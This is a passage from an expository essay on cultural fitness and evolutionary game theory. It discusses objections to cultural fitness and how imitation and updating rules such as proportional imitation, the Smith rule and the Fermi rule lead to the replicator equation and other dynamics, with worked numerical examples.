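Strimling and colleagues also argued that repeated learning can make fitness inconsistent. They treated two variants as equally fit if they can coexist stably. Ramsey and De Block illustrate the problem with three versions of a joke. The first is very funny but hard to learn, and the other two are moderately funny, with the third easier to learn than the second. The first might coexist with either of the others, which would make all three equally fit, yet the third would drive out the second. Ramsey and De Block reply that the equal fitness of variants in one mix of competitors implies nothing about their fitness in another. The same is true of trees. In a forest with occasional fires and landslides,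 Douglas fir may coexist with hemlock or with spruce, even though one of those two would displace the other if they grew together without Douglas fir.

These answers show that cultural fitness is coherent, but they also imply that it depends on local conditions. It can change when a competing behaviour arrives or when people get more chances to learn, so a value measured in one town may be wrong for another.

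### The triviality objection

A coherent measure of fitness may still explain nothing. Suppose a modeller says that handshakes replaced bows in a town because handshaking had higher cultural fitness, and cites its spread as the evidence. If fitness means the rate of spread, "the fitter behaviour spreads" is true by definition. No record of customs could contradict it, and the modeller could have given the same explanation for bowing if bowing had won. A game model has the same fault if its author picks whatever payoffs reproduce a known outcome.

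Ramsey and De Block cite two early versions of the complaint. The biologist David Sloan Wilson wrote in 1999 that if the opening of Beethoven's Fifth counts as a powerful meme (a unit of culture that people copy) only because it is common, "we have achieved no insight". The philosopher Elliott Sober had complained in 1992 that we seldom understand why ideas differ in fitness.

Biologists faced the same charge of circularity over the phrase "survival of the fittest". Many philosophers answer that fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass may never break, and its fragility has a physical basis that we can examine before anyone drops it. Likewise, a bird may happen to eat a well-camouflaged butterfly before it breeds, while a conspicuous one survives by luck. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, use this example to show that fitness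 can't be the number of offspring an animal actually leaves.

Researchers can measure cultural dispositions too. They could tell both jokes to a few hundred strangers, record how many repeat each one a week later, and predict which will be more common in another town after ten weeks. The prediction could fail, so it isn't true by definition. Even Gabora agrees with Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Henrich that the spread of a practice doesn't prove its cultural fitness. A practice may spread only because it accompanies something popular, as a food additive spreads with a well-liked dish.

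This reply removes the circularity, but it supports an explanation only when there is evidence of the disposition other than the spread it is meant to explain. (Work on historical records of names and words tries to separate selection from chance.) For example, showing that learners copy prestigious people, and that prestigious people shook hands first, identifies a cause of the spread of handshakes, whereas calling handshakes "easy to copy" after the fact adds little. Because cultural fitness is local, evidence from one setting also may not apply in another. Ramsey and De Block argue only that any explanatory power theories of cultural evolution have depends partly on a sound concept of fitness.

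### Fitness as a forecast

Bettencourt and colleagues say that they can break the circle by redefining fitness in terms of learning and inference. They start from the replicator equation for separate generations, xᵢ′ = xᵢWᵢ/W̄, which has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D:

p(H | D) = p(H) × p(D | H) / p(D).

A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to the likelihood p(D | H), the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore define the fitness of type s in environment e as α(e)p(e | s), where p(e | s) is the probability that the type's implicit forecast gives to that environment and α(e) is a scaling factor shared by all types. In the long run, the type with the most accurate forecast grows fastest.

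One example has two tasks, each suited to one of two environments. The tasks could be growing rice, which suits wet years, and growing millet, which suits dry ones. The number of growers of each crop doubles in a year that suits the crop and halves in a year that doesn't. If the two groups start out equal, one wet year takes the rice growers to 80 per cent of the population. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure if rice growers are treated as forecasting a wet year with probability 0.8 and millet growers with probability 0.2.

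However, nobody observed rice growers making a forecast. The 0.8 is the growth factor of 2 divided by 2.5, a scaling factor chosen so that each type's probabilities add up to one. If the growth factors came from watching rice spread, the forecasts only restate them, and the triviality objection still applies. The redefinition does require a modeller to specify which environments favour which type, so someone who had measured growth in wet and dry years could predict the effect of a wet decade. But that prediction depends on the earlier measurements, as in the reply that treats fitness as a disposition.

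### Culture as ecology

Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André proposed in *The ecological approach to culture* (2025) that theorists could do without the idea of cultural inheritance altogether. Elephants wear trails into the ground, and other elephants follow them because walking there is easier. People likewise leave behind roads, tools, texts and institutions that others use. Baumard and André point out that biologists don't treat a forest as the output of a second inheritance system, and write that culture "is not a transmitted substance".

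The only fitness in this account is biological inclusive fitness, which combines a trait's effects on the individual's own reproduction and on that of relatives who share its genes. The proposal grew out of earlier work. Baumard, André and colleagues (2023), in *The gene's-eye view of culture*, described cultural products as vehicles that serve people's genes, not as replicators in their own right. André, Baumard and Boyer, in *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, urged modellers to consider what people gain and lose by producing culture, since most models cover only those who adopt it.

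The ecological approach would give celibacy in the town no fitness of its own. Young people grow up among priests who have a house, an income and their neighbours' respect, and they respond with desires that natural selection shaped long ago. A priest might even help to raise nieces and nephews.

*Evolution and Human Behavior* published a series of replies to the proposal. Iritani and West welcomed it in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, because biologists already have equations for populations that change their surroundings and respond to the changes. They added that theorists who follow both direct and indirect routes of cultural transmission can easily count the same fitness twice, and that these equations avoid the error. *Ecology and the production of cultural materials* (2025) also supports the approach, arguing that it avoids the ambiguities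 of "inheritance".

Tennie (2025) objects to the framework in *Ecological frameworks should not deny the importance of transmission*. He and Moore had already argued in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture* (2025) against the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks theorists overrate copying. The anthropologist Zachary Garfield (2025), in *Legacy and constraint in the evolution of human culture*, finds the framework compelling but gives cases that fit it awkwardly. Leaders in many small societies deliberately teach rituals and norms whose purpose learners can't see. In many herding communities, elders control who may marry, so a young person can't ignore their rules the way an elephant can ignore a trail. Garfield says such enforcement produces stability that resembles inheritance.

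Baumard and André could answer that the elders are part of a young person's environment. But even if inclusive fitness explains why people care about respect and income, a modeller may not be able to use it to predict how many of the next hundred young people will join the priesthood. For that, the modeller needs a rule for how people change their behaviour in response to what they see around them.

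## Fitness as the product of an updating rule

In a third approach, the modeler specifies how often people reconsider their strategy, what they look at when they do, and how likely they are to switch. These assumptions give an equation for the whole population, and a strategy's fitness is its growth rate in that equation. Payoffs are only information that people respond to, so they can be dollars even if money has no effect on how many children anyone has.

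### From switching to growth

The economist William Sandholm developed the general framework. In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), he assumes that people reconsider their strategies only occasionally and respond to the present situation without forecasting. Each person can switch strategies only when an imaginary alarm clock rings, which happens at random intervals. An updating rule, which Sandholm calls a revision protocol, gives the rate ρᵢⱼ at which someone using strategy i switches to strategy j. These rates may depend on current payoffs and on how common each strategy is.

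Let xᵢ again be the share of the population using strategy i. In a short time dt, a fraction xⱼρⱼᵢdt of the population switches from j to i, and a fraction xᵢρᵢⱼdt switches from i to j. Adding up over all the other strategies gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the inflow to strategy i and the second term is the outflow. Ramsey and De Block's two components of cultural fitness both appear here, since a catchy behaviour has a large inflow and a sticky one has a small outflow. They had no fixed formula for combining the two components, but a modeller who has stated the switching rates can subtract the outflow from the inflow.

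The equation describes the expected change, but actual switches happen partly by chance. Sandholm cites a theorem that a large population will almost certainly stay close to the equation's path over any fixed period. The theorem doesn't cover unlimited time, and it is of little use for a village of twenty, where the last hard bargainer may switch strategies by chance, after which nobody is left to copy hard bargaining from.

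### Proportional imitation

Under proportional imitation, a person who reconsiders meets someone at random and compares payoffs. If the other person earned more, the first copies them with a probability proportional to the difference, and otherwise changes nothing. Sandholm credits the rule to Helbing in 1992 and Schlag in 1998. Write [a]₊ for a when a is positive and 0 when it isn't. The chance of meeting a user of j is xⱼ, so

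ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊.

Putting this into the equation for inflow and outflow gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊

= xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − [fⱼ − fᵢ]₊)

= xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

= xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

The third line follows because one of the two brackets is always zero, leaving the payoff difference with the correct sign. The last line follows because the shares add up to one. The result is the replicator equation that Taylor and Jonker derived from births, but here there are no births and the population size is constant. The extra growth of a strategy with a higher payoff is proportional to its extra payoff because the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference.

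Suppose a quarter of the people who quarrel over prices are Hawks and the rest are Doves. A Hawk then makes $1.25 per quarrel on average, and a Dove makes $0.75. Suppose also that each person reconsiders their strategy once a month on average, meets someone at random, and copies that person's strategy if it earns more on average, with a probability equal to the difference in dollars. Three quarters of the people are Doves, a quarter of the Doves who reconsider meet a Hawk, and half of those switch, so 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.094 of the population, changes from Dove to Hawk per month. No Hawks switch, because Doves earn less. The share of Hawks therefore initially rises by about 9.4 percentage points a month. It stops rising at one half, where both strategies earn $0.50 per quarrel.

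The multiplier k from the two-group game is now a ratio of switching rates, which an observer could estimate by counting switches.

### Why someone might copy in this way

*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996; journal version 1998) gave a reason to assume proportional imitation other than that it produces the right equation. Schlag considered people who choose repeatedly from the same options without knowing what each pays on average. Payoffs are random but lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. After each round, a person sees what one other person chose and earned, and forgets everything earlier. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the options pay and whatever other people are currently choosing, and called such rules "improving".

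Under an improving rule, people can switch only by copying an option they have just observed, because any other option might be the worst one available. Schlag also proved that when users of two different options observe each other, the chance that the first copies the second, minus the chance that the second copies the first, must be proportional to the payoff the second just received minus the payoff the first just received.

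The rule of always copying someone who did better fails this test. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe option always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so it averages 4. Under this rule, a user of the safe option who observes a user of the risky one switches 40 per cent of the time, and a user of the risky option who observes a user of the safe one switches 60 per cent of the time. The population drifts towards the option with the lower average because people can't tell whether a higher payoff came from a better option or from luck. Under proportional imitation, if the probability of switching is a tenth of the payoff difference, the switching rates are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 towards the risky option and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 away from it. The better option spreads because large gains now count for more than small ones.

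The rule "never switch" also counts as improving, so Schlag needed a way to choose among improving rules. The best ones raise expected payoffs as fast as possible in every situation, which requires the probability of copying to rise with the payoff difference as steeply as the range of payoffs allows. Among these, proportional imitation is the only rule that never copies someone who did worse, and it involves the least switching. If payoffs had no upper or lower limit, no improving rule would ever raise expected payoffs, because a copying probability proportional to the payoff difference would have to exceed one.

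This argument supports the rule only for people who know very little. Schlag notes that people who could see the average payoffs of both options would do best by always copying the better one, and that people who knew everything about the situation would choose a best reply. In *Which one should I imitate?*, each person observes two others instead of one, and no single rule is best in every situation. Schlag recommended a variant of proportional imitation, which leads to a close relative of the replicator equation.

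In a game, the guarantee also holds only while opponents keep behaving as they do now. Each Dove who copies a Hawk can expect to gain, but as Hawks rise from a quarter to half of the population, average earnings fall from 87.5 to 50 cents per quarrel.

### Comparing single results

The 1.25 and 0.75 dollars are averages over many quarrels, but someone who observes a stranger usually sees only one result. A well-known 2005 proof connected imitation to the replicator equation by assuming that people compare averages and sometimes copy those who did worse. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, makes neither assumption.

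In Fontanari's model, everyone plays one game against a random opponent. A randomly chosen player then observes another randomly chosen player, and copies the other's strategy only if the other earned more. The probability of copying is the difference between their payoffs divided by Δ, the largest possible difference between users of different strategies.

Take a user of A who has just earned a and a user of B who has just earned b. Either is equally likely to be the observer. If a is larger, only the user of B might switch, with probability (a − b)/Δ. If b is larger, only the user of A might switch, with probability (b − a)/Δ. In both cases the expected net movement towards A is (a − b)/Δ, which is negative in the second case. Now average over all such pairs. The average of the differences is the difference between the averages, so in a large population

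dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)/Δ,

where x is the share using A. This is the replicator equation for two strategies, running at a speed set by Δ.

When two Hawks meet in the price quarrels, one wins 2 dollars and the other loses 4, so −1 is only their average payoff. The largest gap between a Hawk's payoff and a Dove's is therefore 5 dollars. When a quarter of the population are Hawks, about 4.1 per cent of the population now switches to Hawk each month and about 2.2 per cent switches to Dove. The share of Hawks rises by a net 1.9 percentage points, a fifth of the earlier figure, and still comes to rest at one half.

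The averaging works only if the copying probability is a straight-line function of the payoff difference. Fontanari points out that the popular Fermi rule, which is S-shaped, therefore doesn't lead to the replicator equation when people compare single results. A curved rule can change the outcome of the price quarrels. A Hawk who has just won has earned more than any Dove, and a Hawk who has just been injured has earned less. Hawks win more than half of their quarrels as long as any Doves remain, so if people always copy someone who did better, more of them switch to Hawk than away from it. The Hawks take over entirely, although they then lose an average of a dollar per quarrel.

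### Other routes to the same equation

Imitation can produce the replicator equation even if people don't compare their own payoff with anyone else's. In "imitation of success", a person looks only at what the other earned and copies strategy j at the rate xⱼ(fⱼ − K), where K is a constant no higher than the lowest payoff. The inflow to strategy i is xᵢ(fᵢ − K) and the outflow is xᵢ(f̄ − K). Subtracting the outflow from the inflow cancels K and gives the replicator equation, in which xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

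People may also imitate out of dissatisfaction. They look only at their own payoff, and the less they earn, the more likely they are to copy whomever they meet. The rate of switching from strategy i to strategy j is xⱼ(K − fᵢ), with K now at least as high as the highest payoff. The inflow to strategy i is xᵢ(K − f̄), the outflow is xᵢ(K − fᵢ), and the difference is again xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). Both versions need payoffs with known limits, or some of the rates would be negative.

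A related rule leads to the adjusted equation, which divides by the average payoff. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller et al., 2024) derives it from a simplified model of honeybees choosing a nest site. Scouts dance longer for better sites, and other bees follow the first dance they come across. No bee compares two sites, but better sites attract more followers because bees are more likely to come across longer dances. The adjusted equation requires payoffs with a natural zero, and dance length has one.

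The replicator equation can describe one person learning alone. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Borgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a learner who chooses each action with some probability and receives a reward r, which must lie between 0 and 1. Under a rule named after the economist John Cross, the probability p of the action just taken rises by r(1 − p), and the probability q of any other action falls by rq. For example, Ann might start with a 0.25 probability of bargaining hard. If she bargains hard and gets a reward of 0.4, that probability rises to 0.55. If she bargains softly and gets the same reward, it falls to 0.15.

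Let pᵢ be the probability of action i and fᵢ its average reward. Action i gains when Ann takes it and loses when she takes any other, so the expected change in pᵢ is

pᵢfᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼfⱼpᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

The derivation needs no population or imitation, and pᵢ is now the probability that one person chooses strategy i. However, the result describes only the expected change, and a real learner's probabilities fluctuate, as Ann's did. Borgers and Sarin therefore took a limit in which the learner makes many very small adjustments.

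Borgers and Sarin described the contents of a decision maker's mind as a "population of ideas". Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2018), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, take up the phrase and consider learners who gradually forget. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, their equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(fᵢ − f̄) − λ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)].

The term with λ pulls the learner towards using every action equally often, and it is stronger for learners who forget faster. The expression has the replicator form again if fitness is redefined as fᵢ − λ ln xᵢ. A rarely used action then has extra fitness although its payoff is unchanged, so fitness differs from payoff even in the replicator equation.

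The result for an individual learner also doesn't automatically extend to a population of learners. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) assumed that everyone in a population uses Cross's rule. The modeller then has to track how many people hold each set of probabilities, and the replicator equation is only a special case.

### Rules that lead to other equations

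Sandholm also lists four well-known rules that don't rely on imitation. The table gives the equation for each and how fast the share of Hawks rises from one quarter. In the best-response equation, bᵢ is 1 for the strategy with the highest current payoff and 0 for the others, provided there is no tie. In the logit equation, η measures how noisy people's choices are, and the rate in the table uses η = 1.

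| Equation | What a person does when reconsidering | dxᵢ/dt | Rise in Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replicator** | copies a better-paid person, in proportion to the difference | xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) | 0.094 |
| **Best response** | takes the strategy that currently pays best | bᵢ − xᵢ | 0.75 |
| **Logit** | usually takes a strategy that pays well, but sometimes errs | exp(fᵢ/η)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/η) − xᵢ | 0.37 |
| **Brown–von Neumann–Nash** | takes a strategy that pays more than the population average | [fᵢ − f̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ[fⱼ − f̄]₊ | 0.28 |
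| **Smith** | picks a strategy from a list and takes it if it pays more than their own | Σⱼ xⱼ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊ | 0.375 |

The sizes of these numbers depend on how often people reconsider, but all five are positive, and all five equations have a rest point at one half. Logit choice approximates best response when η is small and random choice when η is large. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation dates from 1950, and Nash used a version of it to prove that every game has an equilibrium. The transport researcher M. J. Smith introduced his equation in 1984 to describe drivers changing routes.

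The Smith rule differs from proportional imitation only in that a reviser draws the alternative from a list of all the strategies instead of from another person. In a town with no Hawks, an imitator has no Hawk to copy, so the share of Hawks stays at zero, even though a lone Hawk would make 2 dollars per quarrel and the Doves make 1. Under the other four rules, Hawks appear at once. Everyone playing Dove is therefore a resting point of the replicator equation but not a Nash equilibrium. Sandholm notes that such resting points disappear if people sometimes consider strategies that nobody is using, rather than only imitating.

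People also need different information to follow each rule. For best response and logit choice, they must know the current payoff of every strategy. For the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, they must also know the average payoff in the population, which Sandholm thinks people could rarely find out unless a planner told them. For the Smith rule, they need to know only two payoffs, but one may belong to a strategy nobody uses. It is hard to see how residents of an all-Dove town, for example, would know a Hawk's payoff.

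### Payoff-monotone dynamics

Many forms of imitation favour strategies with higher payoffs but don't lead to exactly the replicator equation. Theorists call a rule of change payoff-monotone if strategies' growth rates per head always have the same order as their payoffs. That is, gᵢ ≥ gⱼ exactly when fᵢ ≥ fⱼ, where gᵢ is the growth rate (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ. The replicator equation satisfies this condition, as do the other equations in Sandholm's imitative family.

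Under all payoff-monotone dynamics, absent strategies stay absent and every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Other states can also be rest points, as in the all-Dove town, but they aren't stable once somebody tries a better strategy. In a single population with two strategies, the direction of change is also the same under all these dynamics, because the strategy with the higher payoff must gain share. The threshold of one third between habits A and B in the earlier one-population example is therefore the same under any payoff-monotone rule, however strongly people respond to payoff differences.

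Some imitation rules rank strategies' growth rates in the same order as the replicator equation but in different proportions. For example, if three equally common strategies have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, their growth rates per head under the replicator equation are 1, 0 and −1, so the middle strategy holds its share for the moment. Under the "imitative logit" rule, each extra unit of payoff makes a strategy about 2.7 times as attractive to copy. The growth rates are then about 1.00, −0.27 and −0.73, so the middle strategy's share starts to fall immediately. With three or more strategies, or with two groups, such differences can send populations along different paths from the same starting point.

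The four non-imitative rules are not payoff-monotone, because they can introduce strategies that nobody was using. Best response, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith satisfy a weaker condition that Sandholm calls positive correlation, which requires changes in the strategies' shares to be positively correlated with their payoffs whenever the population is changing. Logit choice satisfies only an approximate version of this condition because people make errors.

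### What the approach still needs

An updating rule states how money affects behaviour, which the payoff table left open, and it does so without mentioning children.

The payoffs must still be something people can perceive. Under proportional imitation, people must also be able to compare their own payoff with someone else's, so Grüne-Yanoff's dilemma arises again if payoffs are utilities. Imitation driven by dissatisfaction and Cross's learning rule avoid this, because each person responds only to their own results. But the dissatisfaction rule leads to the replicator equation only if equal payoffs make different people equally likely to switch. This assumption is about behaviour, so it can be tested, unlike the assumption that two people's units of utility are equal.

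The approach also requires evidence for the updating rule. In a model of customs, this means evidence that people follow the rule. A good match between the replicator equation and the history of a custom isn't enough, because several rules lead to that equation. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call the replicator equation the most natural choice in biology but say that social and economic applications may need other rules.

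Theory alone is unlikely to settle which rule people use. Schlag's argument supports proportional imitation only for people who see one other person's result and remember nothing. Bjoernerstedt and Schlag let updating rules compete with one another and found that a class of improving rules could survive. But they modelled that competition with the replicator equation, so their result assumes that rules spread by the kind of process that proportional imitation was supposed to explain for strategies.

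Sandholm accepts that modellers will rarely know people's updating rules precisely, so he studies whole families of rules and looks for conclusions that hold throughout a family. A modeller then needs to know only roughly how people decide. In the price quarrels, if people compare average earnings, the modeller needs to know only that they tend to move towards whatever pays more. With the two groups that have opposite favourites, the modeller also needs to know which group changes faster, because the outcome from an even start depends on it.

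## How far the outcome depends on the updating rule

Suppose option A always yields 1, while option B yields 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, an average of 2. Under proportional imitation, B spreads, as the better option does in Schlag's example of safe and risky options, because B's rare large leads (0.2 × 9 = 1.8) outweigh A's frequent small ones (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If people instead copy whoever just earned more, A spreads, because it wins 80 per cent of the comparisons.

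Now half the population starts with each option, and each person compares results with one random person a month. Under proportional imitation, with a copying probability equal to a tenth of the difference in results, about 77 per cent use B after a year. If people always copy the higher earner, fewer than one in a thousand do. If people instead compared totals from ten rounds, users of B would be ahead 62 per cent of the time and behind 11 per cent, so B would spread under both rules.

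### Small populations and the Fermi rule

In a small population, a strategy can spread or vanish by luck. Modellers therefore often report a takeover probability, the chance that everyone eventually adopts a strategy that one individual introduced. Some calculate it from a model of reproduction and others from a model of imitation, usually without justifying the choice. In *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) proved that the two kinds of model agree in general only for one pair of functions.

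In the reproduction model, an individual with payoff π reproduces at rate f(βπ), where f is the payoff-to-fitness mapping and β is the selection strength. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its rate, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. In the imitation model, two people meet at random, and one copies the other with probability g(βΔ), where Δ is the other person's payoff minus the copier's own and g increases with Δ.

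In both models the number of mutants changes by at most one per step. Let γᵢ be the chance of losing a mutant divided by the chance of gaining one when i of the N individuals are mutants. A single mutant's takeover probability is then

1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the last term multiplies all the ratios up to i = N − 1. If mutants earn π_A and the others earn π_B, the ratios are

- reproduction: γᵢ = f(βπ_B) / f(βπ_A)
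- imitation: γᵢ = g(β(π_B − π_A)) / g(β(π_A − π_B)).

The imitation ratio depends only on the difference between the payoffs. If the models are to agree for every game and every selection strength, the reproduction ratio must also depend only on the difference, and this is true only of an exponential mapping, f(x) = eˣ (apart from constants). Wu and colleagues add the mild assumption that g(x) and g(−x) sum to one. The imitation function must then be

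g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

which modellers call the Fermi rule, after a formula from statistical physics. With a selection strength of 1, a person copies someone who earned 1 more with probability 0.73, someone who earned the same with probability 0.5, and someone who earned 1 less with probability 0.27.

A popular alternative is the linear mapping, f = 1 + βπ, where f is the reproduction rate, π is the payoff and β is the selection strength. Suppose mutants always earn 1, everyone else earns 0, and β = 1. Mutants then reproduce at a rate of 2 and everyone else at a rate of 1. If we add 10 to every payoff, the rates become 12 and 11, and the mutants' relative advantage falls from 100% to about 9%.

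| Takeover probability | payoffs 1 and 0 | payoffs 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear mapping** | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| **Exponential mapping or Fermi rule** | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A mutant with no advantage would have a probability of 0.10. The drop from 0.50 to 0.14 makes sense if payoffs are offspring, because one extra offspring matters less to an animal that already has ten. If payoffs are utilities, the drop is arbitrary because the zero point is arbitrary. The exponential mapping avoids this problem but is still sensitive to the unit. Doubling every payoff raises the probability from 0.63 to 0.86, exactly as doubling the selection strength would.

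The choice of mapping can also reverse which strategy has the advantage. In the stag hunt game, hunting stag gives a payoff of 2.5 if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 1. With ten people and a selection strength of 1 again, under the exponential mapping a lone stag hunter takes over a group of hare hunters with probability 2.1 per cent, and a lone hare hunter takes over a group of stag hunters with probability 0.8 per cent. Under the linear mapping, the figures are 3.6 and 4.0 per cent, so hare hunting has the advantage.

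The theorem is less restrictive if people respond to both payoffs, not only to the difference between them. Wu and colleagues note that every mapping f then has a matching imitation rule, in which a person copies another with probability f(other's payoff) divided by f(other's payoff) + f(own payoff). With the linear mapping, the probability of copying someone who earns 1 more is 2/3 for a person who earns 0, but only 12/23 for a person who earns 10. People may well behave like this, since an extra dollar seems smaller to someone who already has ten. A modeller who chooses between the mappings therefore makes a claim about how people perceive payoffs.

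When selection is weak, most of these disagreements disappear because the game hardly affects what anyone does. With a selection strength of 0.01, the mutant's takeover probability is between 0.104 and 0.105 for both mappings, with or without the added 10. This is barely above the 0.10 that chance alone would give. With a selection strength of 0.1, both mappings favour stag hunting.

### Inferior strategies that survive

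A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy yields a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. Avoiding such strategies is about the weakest requirement of rationality in game theory. The mathematician Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates them, provided that every strategy is present at the start. His result was consistent with the economists' view that selection could take the place of reasoning.

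Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that the result fails for many other updating rules, including the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash rules. Their main example is a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a win pays 1, a draw pays 0 and a loss costs 2. They add a "feeble twin" of Scissors, which wins and loses against the same opponents but always pays slightly less. With a handicap of 0.1, the payoffs to the row player are:

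| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Twin** | −2.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Suppose 20 per cent of people play Rock, 60 per cent Paper, 20 per cent Scissors and nobody Twin. The average payoffs are −1 for Rock, −0.2 for Paper, 0.2 for Scissors and 0.1 for Twin. Under the Smith rule, where people switch at a rate equal to the gain in payoff, Rock and Paper players move to Scissors at a combined rate of 0.48 and to Twin at a rate of 0.40. People switch to Twin even though Scissors has a higher payoff, because Twin's payoff is still much higher than that of Rock or Paper, which 80 per cent of people play.

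Twin players would gain by switching to Scissors, but they switch slowly because the advantage is only 0.1. Meanwhile, the spread of Scissors and Twin makes Rock the best strategy. Rock's spread then favours Paper, and as Paper spreads, more players switch to Scissors and Twin again. The population keeps cycling because a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof starts with a twin that has no handicap. People then join Scissors and Twin at equal rates, but the more common of the two loses more people, so their shares become equal. At some points in each cycle, both shares exceed one sixth. A small handicap moves the cycle only slightly, so Twin survives. Hofbauer and Sandholm also calculated how large the handicap can be before Twin's share no longer keeps returning to a given level:

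| Twin's share repeatedly reaches | Smith rule | Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | handicap up to 0.31 | up to 0.14 |
| **5 per cent** | up to 0.47 | up to 0.19 |
| **1 per cent** | up to 0.66 | up to 0.22 |

These handicaps are large in a game where the payoff for a win is 1. Twin does better under the Smith rule because players compare a new strategy's payoff with their own. A Rock player who is doing badly will switch to Twin even when Twin's payoff is below the population average.

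Under the replicator equation, a handicap of 0.1 halves the ratio of Twin to Scissors about every seven units of time, wherever the population is in its cycle. Nothing offsets this decline, because imitators join each strategy in proportion to the number of people already using it. But it takes very little to change the result. Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts proportional imitation with one part Smith rule, reduced the cost of a loss to 1.1, and found that a slightly handicapped twin survived. They proved more generally that dominated strategies survive in some games under any rule that meets four conditions:

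- small changes in payoffs or shares have only small effects on the direction and speed of change
- whenever shares are changing, their growth rates are positively correlated with the strategies' current payoffs (Sandholm's "positive correlation")
- the population rests only at Nash equilibria
- people start to use an unused strategy when it is the best reply.

The best-response rule eliminates dominated strategies, but it breaks the first condition because a tiny change in payoffs can change the strategy everyone switches to. Logit choice, a noisy version of best response, may not eliminate them. When the noise and the handicap are both very small, Twin's share repeatedly approaches two sevenths.

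Dominated strategies can survive in these examples only if the population never settles. If it did settle under a rule of this kind, it would be at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm also accept that people will avoid a strategy they notice is dominated, but doubt that people can always notice this in large, complicated games. Someone who can see the payoff table for a four-strategy game is unlikely to keep playing Twin, but a shopkeeper with hundreds of ways to run a shop could more plausibly keep using a slightly inferior one.

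### Imitation that favours rare or common strategies

Imitation may not remove dominated strategies. Payoff-monotone rules always remove a strategy that one other strategy dominates, but under these rules people meet one random person and then decide whether to copy them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, point out that people may meet several others first. If they list the strategies they have seen and consider one from the list, rare strategies get more attention than their share of the population would give them. If they consider only the most common strategy they have seen, rare ones get less. Either bias can outweigh a difference in payoff.

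In one example, a person who meets someone using the same strategy tries once more to find someone using a different one. The person then copies the other strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff. Suppose A always has a payoff of 1 and B always has a payoff of 0.8. When two thirds of people use A, an A user finds a B user with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, and a B user finds an A user with probability 8/9. The flow from A to B is then proportional to 2/3 × 5/9 × 0.8, and the flow from B to A is proportional to 1/3 × 8/9 × 1. Both products are about 0.296, so the flows balance and the share of people using the worse strategy stays at one third indefinitely.

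People following this rule look only at the other strategy's payoff, so they sometimes switch to something worse. If they switched only to strategies with higher payoffs than their own, B would die out. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that dominated strategies can survive even under this restriction, in games with four strategies where the population keeps cycling. A dominated strategy can keep almost half the population when there is a bias towards rare strategies, and almost all of it when the bias is towards common ones. Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe the usual assumption that growth rates follow payoffs as "a legacy of the history of evolutionary game theory", since theorists wrote the replicator equation to describe births and only later interpreted it as a model of imitation.

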